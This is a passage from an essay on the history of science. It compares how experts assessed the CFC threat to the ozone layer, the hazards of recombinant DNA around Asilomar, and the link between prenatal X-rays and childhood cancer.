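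The claim comes first-hand from Rowland, who said in the 2007 interview that chemistry departments did not invite him to speak until about 1988, after governments had agreed to limit CFCs and DuPont had decided to stop making them. He added that from 1975 until about 1988, no American from outside his research group applied for a postdoctoral position with him. He managed well because he had stable government funding and a steady supply of excellent applicants from abroad, many from the University of Tokyo.

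Rowland was 80 when he gave the interview, and he was recalling a lack of invitations decades earlier. A list of his lectures from those years would be better evidence. He may have received some invitations. A. R. Ravishankara, one of the three chemists who wrote the 2022 memoir, took up atmospheric chemistry after hearing Rowland lecture on CFCs, although the memoir does not give the place or date. In the 2007 interview, the interviewer remembers Rowland discussing CFCs with an air pollution research group at another California campus, probably in 1975.

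The scientific establishment as a whole did not reject Rowland either. Rowland (1987) recalls that in October 1974 the National Academy of Sciences put him on a five-member panel to judge how urgent the problem was. The Academy elected him a member in 1978, and he shared a major environmental prize in 1983. We can be fairly confident that American chemistry departments largely avoided him, but not that they thought he was wrong. Some may have disapproved of his campaigning, and others may have thought the stratosphere was not their subject.

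### Why the estimates kept changing

Scientists who doubted the size of the threat had good reasons, because the official estimates kept moving. The first upset came from Molina and Rowland themselves. Early in 1976, when the National Academy of Sciences was about to publish a report, they realized that they had neglected a compound called chlorine nitrate:

ClO + NO₂ → ClONO₂

Chlorine held in chlorine nitrate cannot attack ozone. Rowland's group had assumed that there would be too little of this compound to matter, but when they made some in the laboratory, they found that it would probably survive in the stratosphere. According to Brooks, Rowland announced that his earlier estimates of ozone loss had been 20 to 30% too pessimistic, but two months later he found a mistake in the new calculation. The National Academy of Sciences delayed its report by about six months. When the report appeared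 in two volumes in September 1976, Rowland summed up one as "yes" and the other as "but". The next day's newspapers disagreed about whether the Academy wanted a ban on aerosols.

Later estimates of the eventual ozone loss rose and then fell. Maxwell and Briscoe report that an Academy study estimated the loss at 16%, which led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to propose wider controls in 1980. Academy reports from the early 1980s lowered the estimate to between 2 and 4%. One reason was that earlier models had varied only the amount of CFCs, although carbon dioxide and methane were also increasing. Methane reacts with chlorine atoms to form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Some of the new models predicted that ozone would increase in the lower atmosphere.

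Then in 1984 it seemed that the estimate might have to rise again. Rowland had long known that ozone loss would be worse if hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, the two compounds that keep chlorine inactive, reacted with each other. In 1976 he and Molina had found that a mixture of them reacted within five minutes, but their equipment couldn't time anything faster, and a reaction that took five minutes would be too slow to matter in the atmosphere. With better equipment, Rowland and Haruo Sato now found that the chlorine nitrate was gone within one second. When modellers included this reaction, the predicted loss rose from 4% to 32%, but nobody had evidence that the reaction happened in the stratosphere.

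The models were also simplifications. Haas counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light in the stratosphere, and most models included no more than about 150 of these. Their results depended heavily on how fast CFC use would grow. Statisticians had searched the ozone records since 1974 without finding a loss, and DuPont was correct when it said in 1979 that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion. A careful expert in 1983 could have concluded that a loss of a few percent over many decades left plenty of time.

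DuPont responded to the lower estimates by ending its research into substitutes. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, said customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were available. He was probably right, but DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence required it, and the research would have made that easier.

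### The hole that nobody had predicted

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since 1957. In the early 1980s Joseph Farman and his colleagues noticed that the October values, in the southern spring, were falling sharply. At first they suspected their instruments, partly because a NASA satellite was measuring ozone worldwide and they had not heard of it finding anything odd. A Japanese group published similar readings in 1984 without recognizing their importance. Farman's team published in May 1985 and suggested that CFCs were responsible. Andersen and colleagues point out that this suggestion went beyond the team's evidence.

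The satellite had also recorded the unusually low values, but NASA's software set them aside and flagged them for checking because they were near the limit of what the instrument could detect. Rowland thought critics had treated the satellite team unfairly, since an unexpected reading at the limit of detection may well be a fault. After Farman's paper, the team rechecked the data and found that the depleted area was larger than the United States.

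Everyone had missed the hole, including the people who had warned about CFCs. The original hypothesis placed the main loss about 40 kilometres up and expected it to develop gradually. The hole was at around 20 kilometres and had appeared within a few years. The explanation involved the reaction that Rowland and Sato had studied. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, even the dry stratosphere forms ice clouds, and on their surfaces the two inactive compounds react:

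HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When sunlight returns in spring it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone within weeks.

For two years scientists argued about whether this explanation was right. Rowland recalls that chemists tended to favour a chemical cause and meteorologists a meteorological one, such as a natural change in air movement. He thought their training explained the split, because chemists run experiments with a beginning and an end and so look for a single cause, whereas meteorologists always arrive in the middle of something and look for cycles. If he was right, the split came from the scientists' disciplines rather than from a wish to protect a product. The meteorologists' suspicion was also reasonable at first, because ozone varies naturally. In 1986 an expedition to Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide from the ground and later worked out its altitude, which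 pointed to chlorine as the cause. But the team had to take the data home to finish the analysis, and Molina thought the results received less attention than they deserved.

In August and September 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the stratosphere over Antarctica. On 23 August, instruments on board measured abundant chlorine monoxide but almost no change in ozone. By 16 September, two-thirds of the ozone had disappeared, and chlorine monoxide was still abundant. A change in the winds might have lowered the ozone, but it would not explain why the same air contained so much chlorine monoxide. The flights convinced almost all atmospheric scientists that chlorine caused the ozone loss and that most of the chlorine came from manufactured chemicals.

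By coincidence, on the same day, 16 September, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. The negotiators had therefore agreed on it before they could have seen the strongest evidence.

Scientists still did not know whether ozone was falling anywhere that people lived. Robert Watson of NASA had organized the Ozone Trends Panel, which grew to well over a hundred scientists, to re-examine the records. Neil Harris, a student of Rowland's, compared monthly measurements from Arosa in Switzerland before and after 1970 and found less ozone in the later winters. The panel then compared two 11-year periods at every northern station with a long enough record, so that the sunspot cycle would not distort the result. Every station north of 30 degrees had less winter ozone in the second period. Earlier statisticians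 had missed the loss because they assumed it would be the same all year and so concentrated on the steadier summer months. On 15 March 1988 the panel reported that ozone in the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter.

### Twenty days in March 1988

DuPont had begun to change its position two years before the panel reported. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran the available models with realistic growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every case. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not grow. That September the company publicly supported international limits, although it still saw no need for immediate cuts.

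On 4 March 1988 Heckert, by then DuPont's chairman, wrote to US senators. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company's strategy, reproduces part of the letter. Heckert repeated the 1975 promise but added that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He also said there was no available measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone. On 24 March, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel's press conference, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

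DuPont acted within days of getting the evidence it had asked for, so on the most charitable reading it kept its word. But the letter was already hard to defend on 4 March, since the results from the Antarctic flights had been public for months. McFarland, the only industry scientist on the panel, probably had a good idea of what the panel would report, though he may not have been free to tell DuPont's chairman. A DuPont manager later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision, which could be true because the company had already considered them in 1986.

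Governments strengthened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed that industrialized countries would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 international assessment projected that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

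### Profit, persuasion or official assessments?

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's change of position mainly to its commercial interests. After the market for CFC sprays collapsed, American producers had too much capacity, and for more than a decade they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. But customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. An international treaty would therefore improve DuPont's business, and would also bind its European competitors.

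Commercial interest explains why DuPont could afford to give way, but it explains the timing less well. When DuPont stopped working on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, it had already identified possible ones, and CFCs were already only marginally profitable. The main change by 1986 was that the ozone hole and the science had made regulation likely. European producers had much the same long-term interests but moved more slowly. The profits from regulation were also less certain than they looked, since electronics companies soon replaced CFC solvents with water-based cleaning or no cleaning at all, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs.

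Haas gives more credit to an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem and persuaded governments and companies to act. He argues that its greatest success was influencing the United States and DuPont. McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the largest producer, is a good example of how this could work. He and Steed also show that a producer's employees can reach a conclusion unwelcome to it. However, Haas relied partly on interviews from 1988 to 1990, when people on the winning side may have overestimated their own part in the outcome. Many of the same scientists had also made the case in the early 1980s, with little effect.

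Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) emphasizes a third explanation, the influence of formal scientific assessments, in which a panel of experts reviews all the evidence and issues a joint judgement. Rowland said in 1976 that before the Academy's report there had been "a couple of crackpots" warning about CFCs, and afterwards there were a couple of crackpots and the National Academy of Sciences. Reassuring assessments influenced people too. The EPA proposed wider controls after a high estimate, and the pressure for them eased after the low ones. Steed and McFarland used methods similar to those of a 1985 international assessment, and the 1988 panel prompted DuPont's final decision.

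Of the three, the assessments best explain when DuPont acted. They do not explain everything, because shoppers abandoned CFC sprays before the Academy had reported, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole. Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a hole in the sky alarmed the public more than a gradual decline could have. The assessments also had more influence because DuPont could comply profitably.

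### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, which farmers use mainly to grow strawberries and tomatoes, is a useful comparison because the same treaty covers it and CFCs. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) describes how the United States kept using it well past the 2005 deadline. American growers and the chemical's producers opposed the ban, and in 2003 the United States threatened to leave the treaty. Experts with ties to the industry disputed whether the alternatives worked.

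The rules were also looser for methyl bromide than for CFCs. A country could keep using CFCs only where they were essential, for example to health or the functioning of society. To keep using methyl bromide, it had to show that the growers concerned had no workable and affordable alternative, and that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt their market. Exemptions therefore depended heavily on what the experts said about the alternatives.

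CFCs and methyl bromide both had a treaty, scientific assessments and a network of experienced experts, so these were not enough to guarantee a quick phase-out. Industry experts made up most of the CFC panels too, so their presence doesn't explain the difference. Andersen and colleagues note that the treaty's organizers had favoured people from companies and armed forces that had promised to give up CFCs. Those experts had a reason to find alternatives that worked, while many of the experts on methyl bromide had a reason to criticize alternatives to it.

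This supports Maxwell and Briscoe's emphasis on commercial interests, but Gareau also found more scientific uncertainty about methyl bromide than about CFCs, and some growers may have had no good replacement. The experts he describes mostly argued about whether farmers could manage without the chemical, so the comparison is better evidence of what speeds up a phase-out than of what persuades scientists that a danger is real.

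## Why did molecular biologists first warn about recombinant DNA and then decide the danger was small?

In 1974 molecular biologists developing recombinant DNA asked their colleagues to stop some experiments, although nobody had been hurt. By 1978 several of them were saying they had exaggerated the danger.

The simplest explanation is that biologists took a precaution, studied the question and found that they could relax. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky and the historian Susan Wright argue instead that biologists united against outside control before the evidence was in, with commercial prospects in view.

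### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Biologists usually copy a piece of DNA from another organism by attaching it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and can pass to one another. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA along with its own each time it divides. A single cell soon becomes a colony whose members all have the same piece, which is why biologists call the method cloning.

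Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, the virus seemed harmless in monkeys but caused tumours in mice and hamsters, and had made human cells cancerous in the test tube. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy the genes for her to study.

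The feared accident could happen during routine laboratory work. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), he recalls that biologists used to draw up cultures by mouth, with only a cotton plug in the tube for protection. Someone might swallow the bacteria, which might settle in the gut or pass their plasmids to the bacteria already there. If the tumour genes then got into human cells, they might cause cancer years later, by which time the bacteria could have spread to other people. Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was.

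Mertz described her plan at a summer course in June 1971, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to Pollack and Cobb's *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022), Pollack and a colleague also drafted a warning letter to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it.

Berg saw no real danger at first, but he asked other scientists, including virologists who worked on SV40. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of Europe's part in the controversy, describes how he and about 80 others discussed the hazards until midnight at a summer school in Sicily that year. He later told *Discover* that he had decided he couldn't know whether the experiment was completely safe. By the end of 1971 he had postponed it.

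In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it will join easily. She used it to make SV40 hybrids. Putting them into bacteria might have made her the first person to clone a gene, but she sterilized them instead. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco cloned plasmid DNA in 1973. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then joined them to clone frog DNA, which he chose because it was unlikely to raise safety concerns. Berg learned of the frog experiment only after it had worked, and was upset.

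Berg's laboratory therefore lost a famous first through caution, which is not what financial interest or pride in a discovery would lead one to expect. Mertz also had reasons for caution besides cancer. As a student at MIT she had taken a class in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed the military and eugenic uses of gene manipulation, and she thought society should decide whether it wanted such research.

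### The moratorium of 1974

Boyer mentioned the first cloning results at a conference in June 1973. Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA", and that afternoon two researchers asked the organizers to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study, and the Academy put Berg in charge. He soon had another reason to hurry when, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, he was "really shocked" that some of the scientists requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

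In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The scientists also asked for NIH guidelines and an international meeting. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

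The signatories had no evidence of harm, but they temporarily took on the burden of proving their own work safe, which Kehoe and DuPont never did. Other biologists tolerated more risk before acting. At an earlier meeting on tumour viruses, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and later became one of the eleven signatories, replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the research.

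### Who was at Asilomar, and what they left out

In February 1975, about 150 scientists chosen by Berg, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. David Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, human genetic engineering and military uses. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how people often saw the experiments on bacteria as the start of the human genetic engineering they had been hearing about since the 1960s.

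The organizers considered inviting Signer but did not, after he proposed to talk about eugenics and about who should control the direction of research. He belonged to the genetics branch of Science for the People, a radical group that sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The people who wrote it were themselves bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

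The narrow agenda was defensible, because the participants had three and a half days to decide about laboratory safety and an argument about eugenics would not have helped. But limiting the question to how bacteria and viruses behave also let molecular biologists claim that they were the only experts needed to answer it.

Even that claim was doubtful. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked the panel that had drafted strict rules for plasmid work which of its members had handled bacteria that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* similarly notes that biochemists did most of the early experiments in the field and were less used to biological hazards than microbiologists.

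Anderson himself thought the panel was too strict. He and another British scientist presented evidence that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that molecular biologists used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Some of the initial alarm may therefore have come from people who knew a lot about DNA but little about infection. Yet knowing about infection did not always reassure people. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who had worked for years with natural hybrids of SV40, was the most persistent advocate of caution at the meeting and wrote a minority report alone.

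On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on having a say and that courts might hold them liable for injuries. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final word on their rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined "to close ranks" and finish what they had begun. The next day they agreed to resume work under safeguards and to keep deferring the most worrying experiments. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen. Watson had already called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer, an organizer, had asked him what had changed in six months.

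So the fear of outside control was already influencing biologists in 1975, when it pushed them towards restrictions.

The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules and in July 1976 published full guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, such as a weakened version of K-12 that Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had developed. The guidelines applied only to researchers with federal funding. They also lacked a clear procedure for revision, which LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, calls a bigger mistake than their strictness in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir.

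The guidelines did not calm the public. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a local politician warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory", and Harvard and MIT suspended some of their work until a citizens' board had studied the matter. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under rules that Time called only slightly stricter than the NIH's. By then members of Congress were preparing legislation.

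### What biologists learned about the danger

In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that anyone adding foreign DNA to the K-12 strain was unlikely to turn it into a dangerous gut pathogen. The strain came from a patient at Stanford's hospital in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it was poorly suited to life in the gut. Fredrickson says the plasmid panel at Asilomar had already made similar calculations, but the debate had moved too fast for people to reflect on them.

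The Falmouth conclusion was narrower than it sounded, because a bacterium that cannot start an epidemic might still harm the person who swallows it, or pass its plasmid to a hardier strain before it dies.

Biologists also discovered introns in 1977. These are stretches of DNA inside the genes of higher organisms that a cell has to cut out of the gene's message before it can make the right protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a natural animal gene would probably not work in them. That obstacle did not apply to artificial genes without introns, which companies were designing so that bacteria could make human proteins. But researchers at least knew which protein to expect from those genes.

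Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH came closest to testing the accident that Pollack had feared. They used polyoma, a tumour virus that infects mice very easily, so mice were a good place to look for any infection caused by viral DNA escaping from bacteria.

They needed to know how infectious the DNA was without its virus. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), from Rowe and Martin's group, reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Even so, the average infective dose was only a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a microgram, or roughly 17 million to 170 million copies of polyoma's genome, which is about 5,300 base pairs long. Mice that swallowed microgram quantities, thousands of times as much, did not become infected.

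The group also cloned polyoma DNA in weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice in food and by injection. The mice did not become infected. Some mice did become infected when injected with bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, but much less readily than with polyoma itself.

The DNA could still do harm after being grown in bacteria. In *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, biologists cloned polyoma DNA in Curtiss's crippled strain, extracted it and added it to rat cells in culture. The DNA efficiently made the cells grow like tumour cells, and one large fragment of the genome was enough to do this. The mice that received the bacteria probably stayed healthy because very little of the DNA got out of the bacteria and into their cells.

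The experiments were a fairly good answer to Pollack's objection for polyoma in a weakened host. They provided little evidence about bacteria that make a toxin or a hormone, which could cause harm without any DNA reaching a person's cells, and they did not test hardier strains. They also came late, and Fredrickson complained in his memoir that the Asilomar rules had "hobbled" risk assessment by restricting the experiments that could have measured the risks.

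### "Exaggerated and unwarranted"

Berg and his colleagues were already revising their views in 1977. That September, Berg (1977) sent Daniel Nathans, another of the eleven signatories, four drafts of a public letter. One draft described the original fear, that new genes would spread from *E. coli* into other organisms, as "premature, and probably, unwarranted", though it said biologists needed more experiments on how well engineered organisms survive. It also named two bills before Congress and said they would thwart basic research.

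The wording was firmer by early 1978. In *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, Berg called the earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted", without the qualifier "probably". He cited more than 250 studies without any sign of harm, evidence that engineered organisms competed poorly with their normal relatives, and agreement among infectious disease experts about K-12. This version did not ask for more experiments.

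Nathans (1978) replied that he agreed with the letter and thought it timely, and mentioned that two congressmen had drafted a new bill. He questioned a claim about what the research had revealed, asked whether anyone had really isolated one of the genes on Berg's list, and wanted to drop a reference to public anxiety. He did not question what Berg said about the risks.

Watson was harsher, calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of" (quoted in the magazine Distillations). He titled a 1978 text *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. In January 1979 Berg told Senator Harrison Schmitt that he was "unalterably and unequivocally opposed to legislation" on the research, whether federal, state or local (Berg 1979). By then Singer was complaining that the NIH was relaxing its rules too slowly and that its advisory committee had begun to resemble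 a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

Decades later, Berg thought the group had overestimated the risks, but he still did not share Watson's shame about the moratorium. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most.

### Did the evidence come first?

Wright's *Molecular Politics* compares American and British policy on genetic engineering from 1972 to 1982. She argues that policy did not simply follow the science, because much scientific uncertainty remained. The order of events partly supports her argument.

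| Date | Evidence about the danger | Politics and business |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 1974 | | Biologists call for the moratorium; Stanford applies for a patent on cloning |
| February 1975 | Anderson presents reassuring results on K-12 | Asilomar conference |
| April to July 1976 | | Boyer co-founds the company Genentech; the NIH publishes its guidelines |
| June 1977 | Falmouth meeting | Congress is considering legislation |
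| September 1977 | | Berg circulates his drafts; Senator Edward Kennedy puts off his bill |
| December 1977 | | Genentech announces that bacteria have made a human hormone |
| December 1978 | | The NIH makes its first major relaxation of the rules |
| March 1979 | Rowe and Martin's group publishes its polyoma results | |

Berg changed his mind at least a year before the polyoma results were published, so they cannot explain the change. They also appeared after the first major relaxation of the rules, although officials may have known about them earlier. Berg had the Falmouth conclusions, three years of experience and some evidence that similar mixtures of DNA arise in nature. These were good reasons to think an epidemic unlikely, but they hardly justified calling the fears unwarranted without qualification. The best explanation for that extra confidence is that he was writing the letter to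 stop the bills in Congress.

The threat of legislation explains the biologists' longer-term views less well. Kennedy put off his bill more than a year before the major relaxation of the rules. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the legislation died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen disliked each other. In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organizers were still asking the NIH to make its remaining rules voluntary. They had won the right to govern themselves by then, so they would have had little reason to ask unless they thought the rules were unnecessary.

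The commercial interest began earlier than many accounts suggest. Yi shows that a licensing manager at Stanford became interested in a patent after reading a newspaper article about cloning in May 1974. Cohen filed an invention disclosure in June, and he and Boyer signed the moratorium letter the following month. Berg and Morrow knew about the patent application before Asilomar, but most participants did not. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work and worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Cohen refused to discuss the patent when a co-author of the early cloning papers asked him about it at the conference.

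None of this shows that money changed anyone's estimate of the danger. Cohen said he would not personally profit from the patent, and *Letter from Robert M. Rosenzweig to Donald S. Fredrickson* (Rosenzweig, June 1976) describes a "lively debate" at Stanford about whether to continue with the application. Financial interest explains Boyer's behaviour better than Berg's or Singer's. Even Genentech's interests were mixed, because the rules helped it win the race to clone human insulin. It avoided the strictest rules by building its genes artificially, while academic rivals working with natural human genes needed P4 laboratories.

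Commercial competition weakened compliance. In early 1977 a researcher in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory kept working with the clones for weeks after discovering the breach before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

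The prospect of cheap insulin could also have made biologists willing to accept a greater risk before acting, even if their estimate of the risk had not changed. Berg's drafts mentioned insulin and other medical proteins alongside the evidence on safety. But he also said his assessment of the risk had changed, so the expected benefits cannot be the whole explanation.

Other industrialized countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time as the United States. Their officials may have found the same evidence convincing, or they may have feared losing a new industry to competitors, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) emphasizes the economic setting.

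Professional identity seems to have most influenced views on who should make the rules. Fredrickson describes the belief that scientists should regulate their own work as the central theme of the controversy. Scientists who believed this might well accept strict rules they had written themselves but fight laws that others proposed, which is roughly what happened between 1975 and 1979. This does not mean they misjudged the danger, and half a century of laboratory cloning has mostly supported their later view that it was small.

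Not all biologists defended the research. Robert Sinsheimer of Caltech campaigned against it as too dangerous. Berg criticized him in *Letter from Paul Berg to Robert L. Sinsheimer*. Sinsheimer's position was somewhat awkward because he was also seeking money for a containment laboratory in which to do that research.

### Organisms that were meant to survive

By about 1982, little remained of the federal controls on laboratory work, and scientists were proposing to release engineered microbes outdoors, for example to protect crops from frost. Scientists had considered E. coli K-12 safe in large part because it could not survive outside the laboratory, but that reasoning did not apply to microbes that had to live on plants to protect them.

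Ecologists and molecular biologists gave regulators different advice about these releases. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) attributes to Bernard Davis the reassuring argument that natural selection should work against new recombinant organisms. Ecologists were more inclined to compare these organisms with species people had introduced from other continents, most of which die out while a few spread disastrously. The later survey of Scandinavian scientists found a similar division over genetically modified crops. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who had voted against the Asilomar statement, had complained that the conference lacked "ecologists with a global point of view".

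Molecular biologists had more influence with regulators in the 1980s, partly because of their field's spectacular successes. Regal (1998), in *A Brief History of Biotechnology Risk Debates and Policies*, adds that the earlier alarm led them to avoid learning about new concerns over releasing engineered organisms. According to Regal, after making thousands of these organisms without an accident, many felt they had foolishly overreacted and did not want to be associated with "kooks". Regal was an ecologist who took part in the dispute, so he had his own profession's standing to defend, but his explanation is plausible. If he is right, a false alarm can make experts dismiss the next warning, even one about a different danger.

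A survey of 430 recombinant DNA scientists, published in 1991, found them more open than this suggests. Of those who responded, 72% thought people should seek ecologists' advice on safety, and 61% said the controversies had made their field more responsible. Only 24% thought the controversies had done more harm than good. Regal accepted these figures, but said the minority who opposed ecologists' involvement were louder and had better connections in government and among investors.

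## What do prenatal X-rays, particle colliders and mirror bacteria add to the comparison?

Leaded gasoline, CFCs and genetic engineering were all commercially valuable, so it is hard to tell whether experts dismissed their risks out of professional pride or for money. Prenatal X-rays are a useful comparison because no industry on that scale depended on them. Particle physicists rejected a fear about a new collider in 1999 and were almost certainly right, so their case can show whether signs of self-interest appear even when experts reach the correct answer. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against making mirror bacteria, although some of them had been working towards that goal.

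### Alice Stewart's survey of childhood cancer

In the early 1950s leukaemia seemed to be growing more common among British children. Alice Stewart, a physician at Oxford's Institute of Social Medicine, looked for causes using a *case-control study*, which compares the past of people who have a disease with that of similar people who don't. Leukaemia was too rare for her to follow healthy children and wait for some to fall ill.

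Bithell, Draper and colleagues (2018) describe her method in *Childhood cancer research in Oxford I*. She obtained the death certificates of children who had died of cancer before the age of ten, and matched each child with a healthy one of the same sex and date of birth from the local birth register. Medical staff then interviewed both mothers, and in most pairs the same person did both interviews.

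Stewart published a preliminary result from 547 pairs in 1956 and a full analysis in 1958. In the full analysis, 178 of 1,299 mothers whose children had died reported an abdominal X-ray during the pregnancy, compared with 93 of the 1,299 other mothers. An X-ray was associated with roughly double the odds of cancer (odds ratio 2.06), and the risk seemed to rise with the number of X-ray films. If the X-rays caused the whole difference, they were responsible for about 7% of the deaths.

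The main objection was that a mother whose child had died might go over her pregnancy again and again and remember an X-ray that the mother of a healthy child would forget. Forgetting could explain the whole result only if the mothers of healthy children had forgotten nearly half of their X-rays. Stewart's team checked the mothers' accounts against hospital and clinic records, which is a good way to catch an X-ray that never happened but a poorer way to find one that a mother has forgotten.

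The epidemiologist Brian MacMahon avoided the problem in *Prenatal X-ray Exposure and Childhood Cancer* (1962). He used hospital records made before the children were born, when nobody could have known which of them would develop cancer. According to Bithell and colleagues, his results were similar to Stewart's.

Doctors had other reasons for doubt. A cohort study of children whose mothers had been X-rayed found no extra cancers, though it was too small to rule them out. Studies of the atomic bombings of Japan suggested a lower risk, but most of that evidence came from people exposed after birth. As late as 2006, *Risk Factors for Acute Leukemia in Children* noted that nobody had yet shown a higher risk of leukaemia in the survivors' offspring.

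Doctors might also have X-rayed women whose pregnancies were already unusual in a way that affected the child. *Pre-natal irradiation and childhood malignancy* (Bithell and Stewart, 1975) found that the mothers' illnesses, age and social class did not explain the link in 8,513 pairs. Twins provided a better test, because doctors X-rayed them five to six times as often as single babies, presumably in many cases just because they were twins. If some underlying problem had caused the cancers, there should have been fewer extra cancers per X-ray among twins. *Childhood cancer after prenatal exposure to diagnostic X-ray examinations in Britain* (Mole, 1990) found a similar excess per X-ray in both groups.

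Richard Doll, who publicly and vehemently disagreed with Stewart, was an epidemiologist, so he was not defending his own profession's equipment. He had used a case-control study to link smoking to lung cancer and then confirmed the link by following thousands of doctors, so it was consistent of him to want similar confirmation of Stewart's finding. But he had also co-authored the cohort study that failed to confirm her finding, which may have made him slower to see that study's weaknesses. He eventually accepted that the X-rays were probably the cause, partly because of doubts about the cohort study.

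### Fewer X-rays, but for another reason

British doctors began to reduce radiation in pregnancy almost as soon as Stewart published, but they were worried about inherited defects rather than childhood cancer. Mole describes a concerted effort, starting in 1956, to protect the reproductive organs of the fetus because radiation there might harm later generations. By early 1958 doctors had slowed the growth in X-rays of pregnant women and had nearly stopped using X-rays to measure the mother's pelvis (pelvimetry). The excess of cancer deaths fell suddenly among children born from 1958 onwards.

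The rate of prenatal X-rays rose again in the 1970s, years after MacMahon's study. Ultrasound, which uses no X-rays, also became more common from 1972. Agreement about the cause of the cancers took longer. In 2009, *Cancer in the offspring of female radiation workers* said it was "now widely accepted" that very low X-ray exposures in the womb can cause childhood cancer.

Doctors acted quickly on a fear about heredity but took decades to accept the evidence about cancer. If attachment to X-rays had been the main obstacle, we would expect them to have resisted both. Stewart's finding may have been harder to accept because it meant that doctors had already killed some children while trying to help their mothers. Harm to future generations was more distant, and nobody could identify the people harmed. Kneale and Stewart (1980), in *Pre-conception X-rays and childhood cancers*, later looked for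 one such harm, cancer in children whose parents had been X-rayed before conceiving them, and found no support for the idea.

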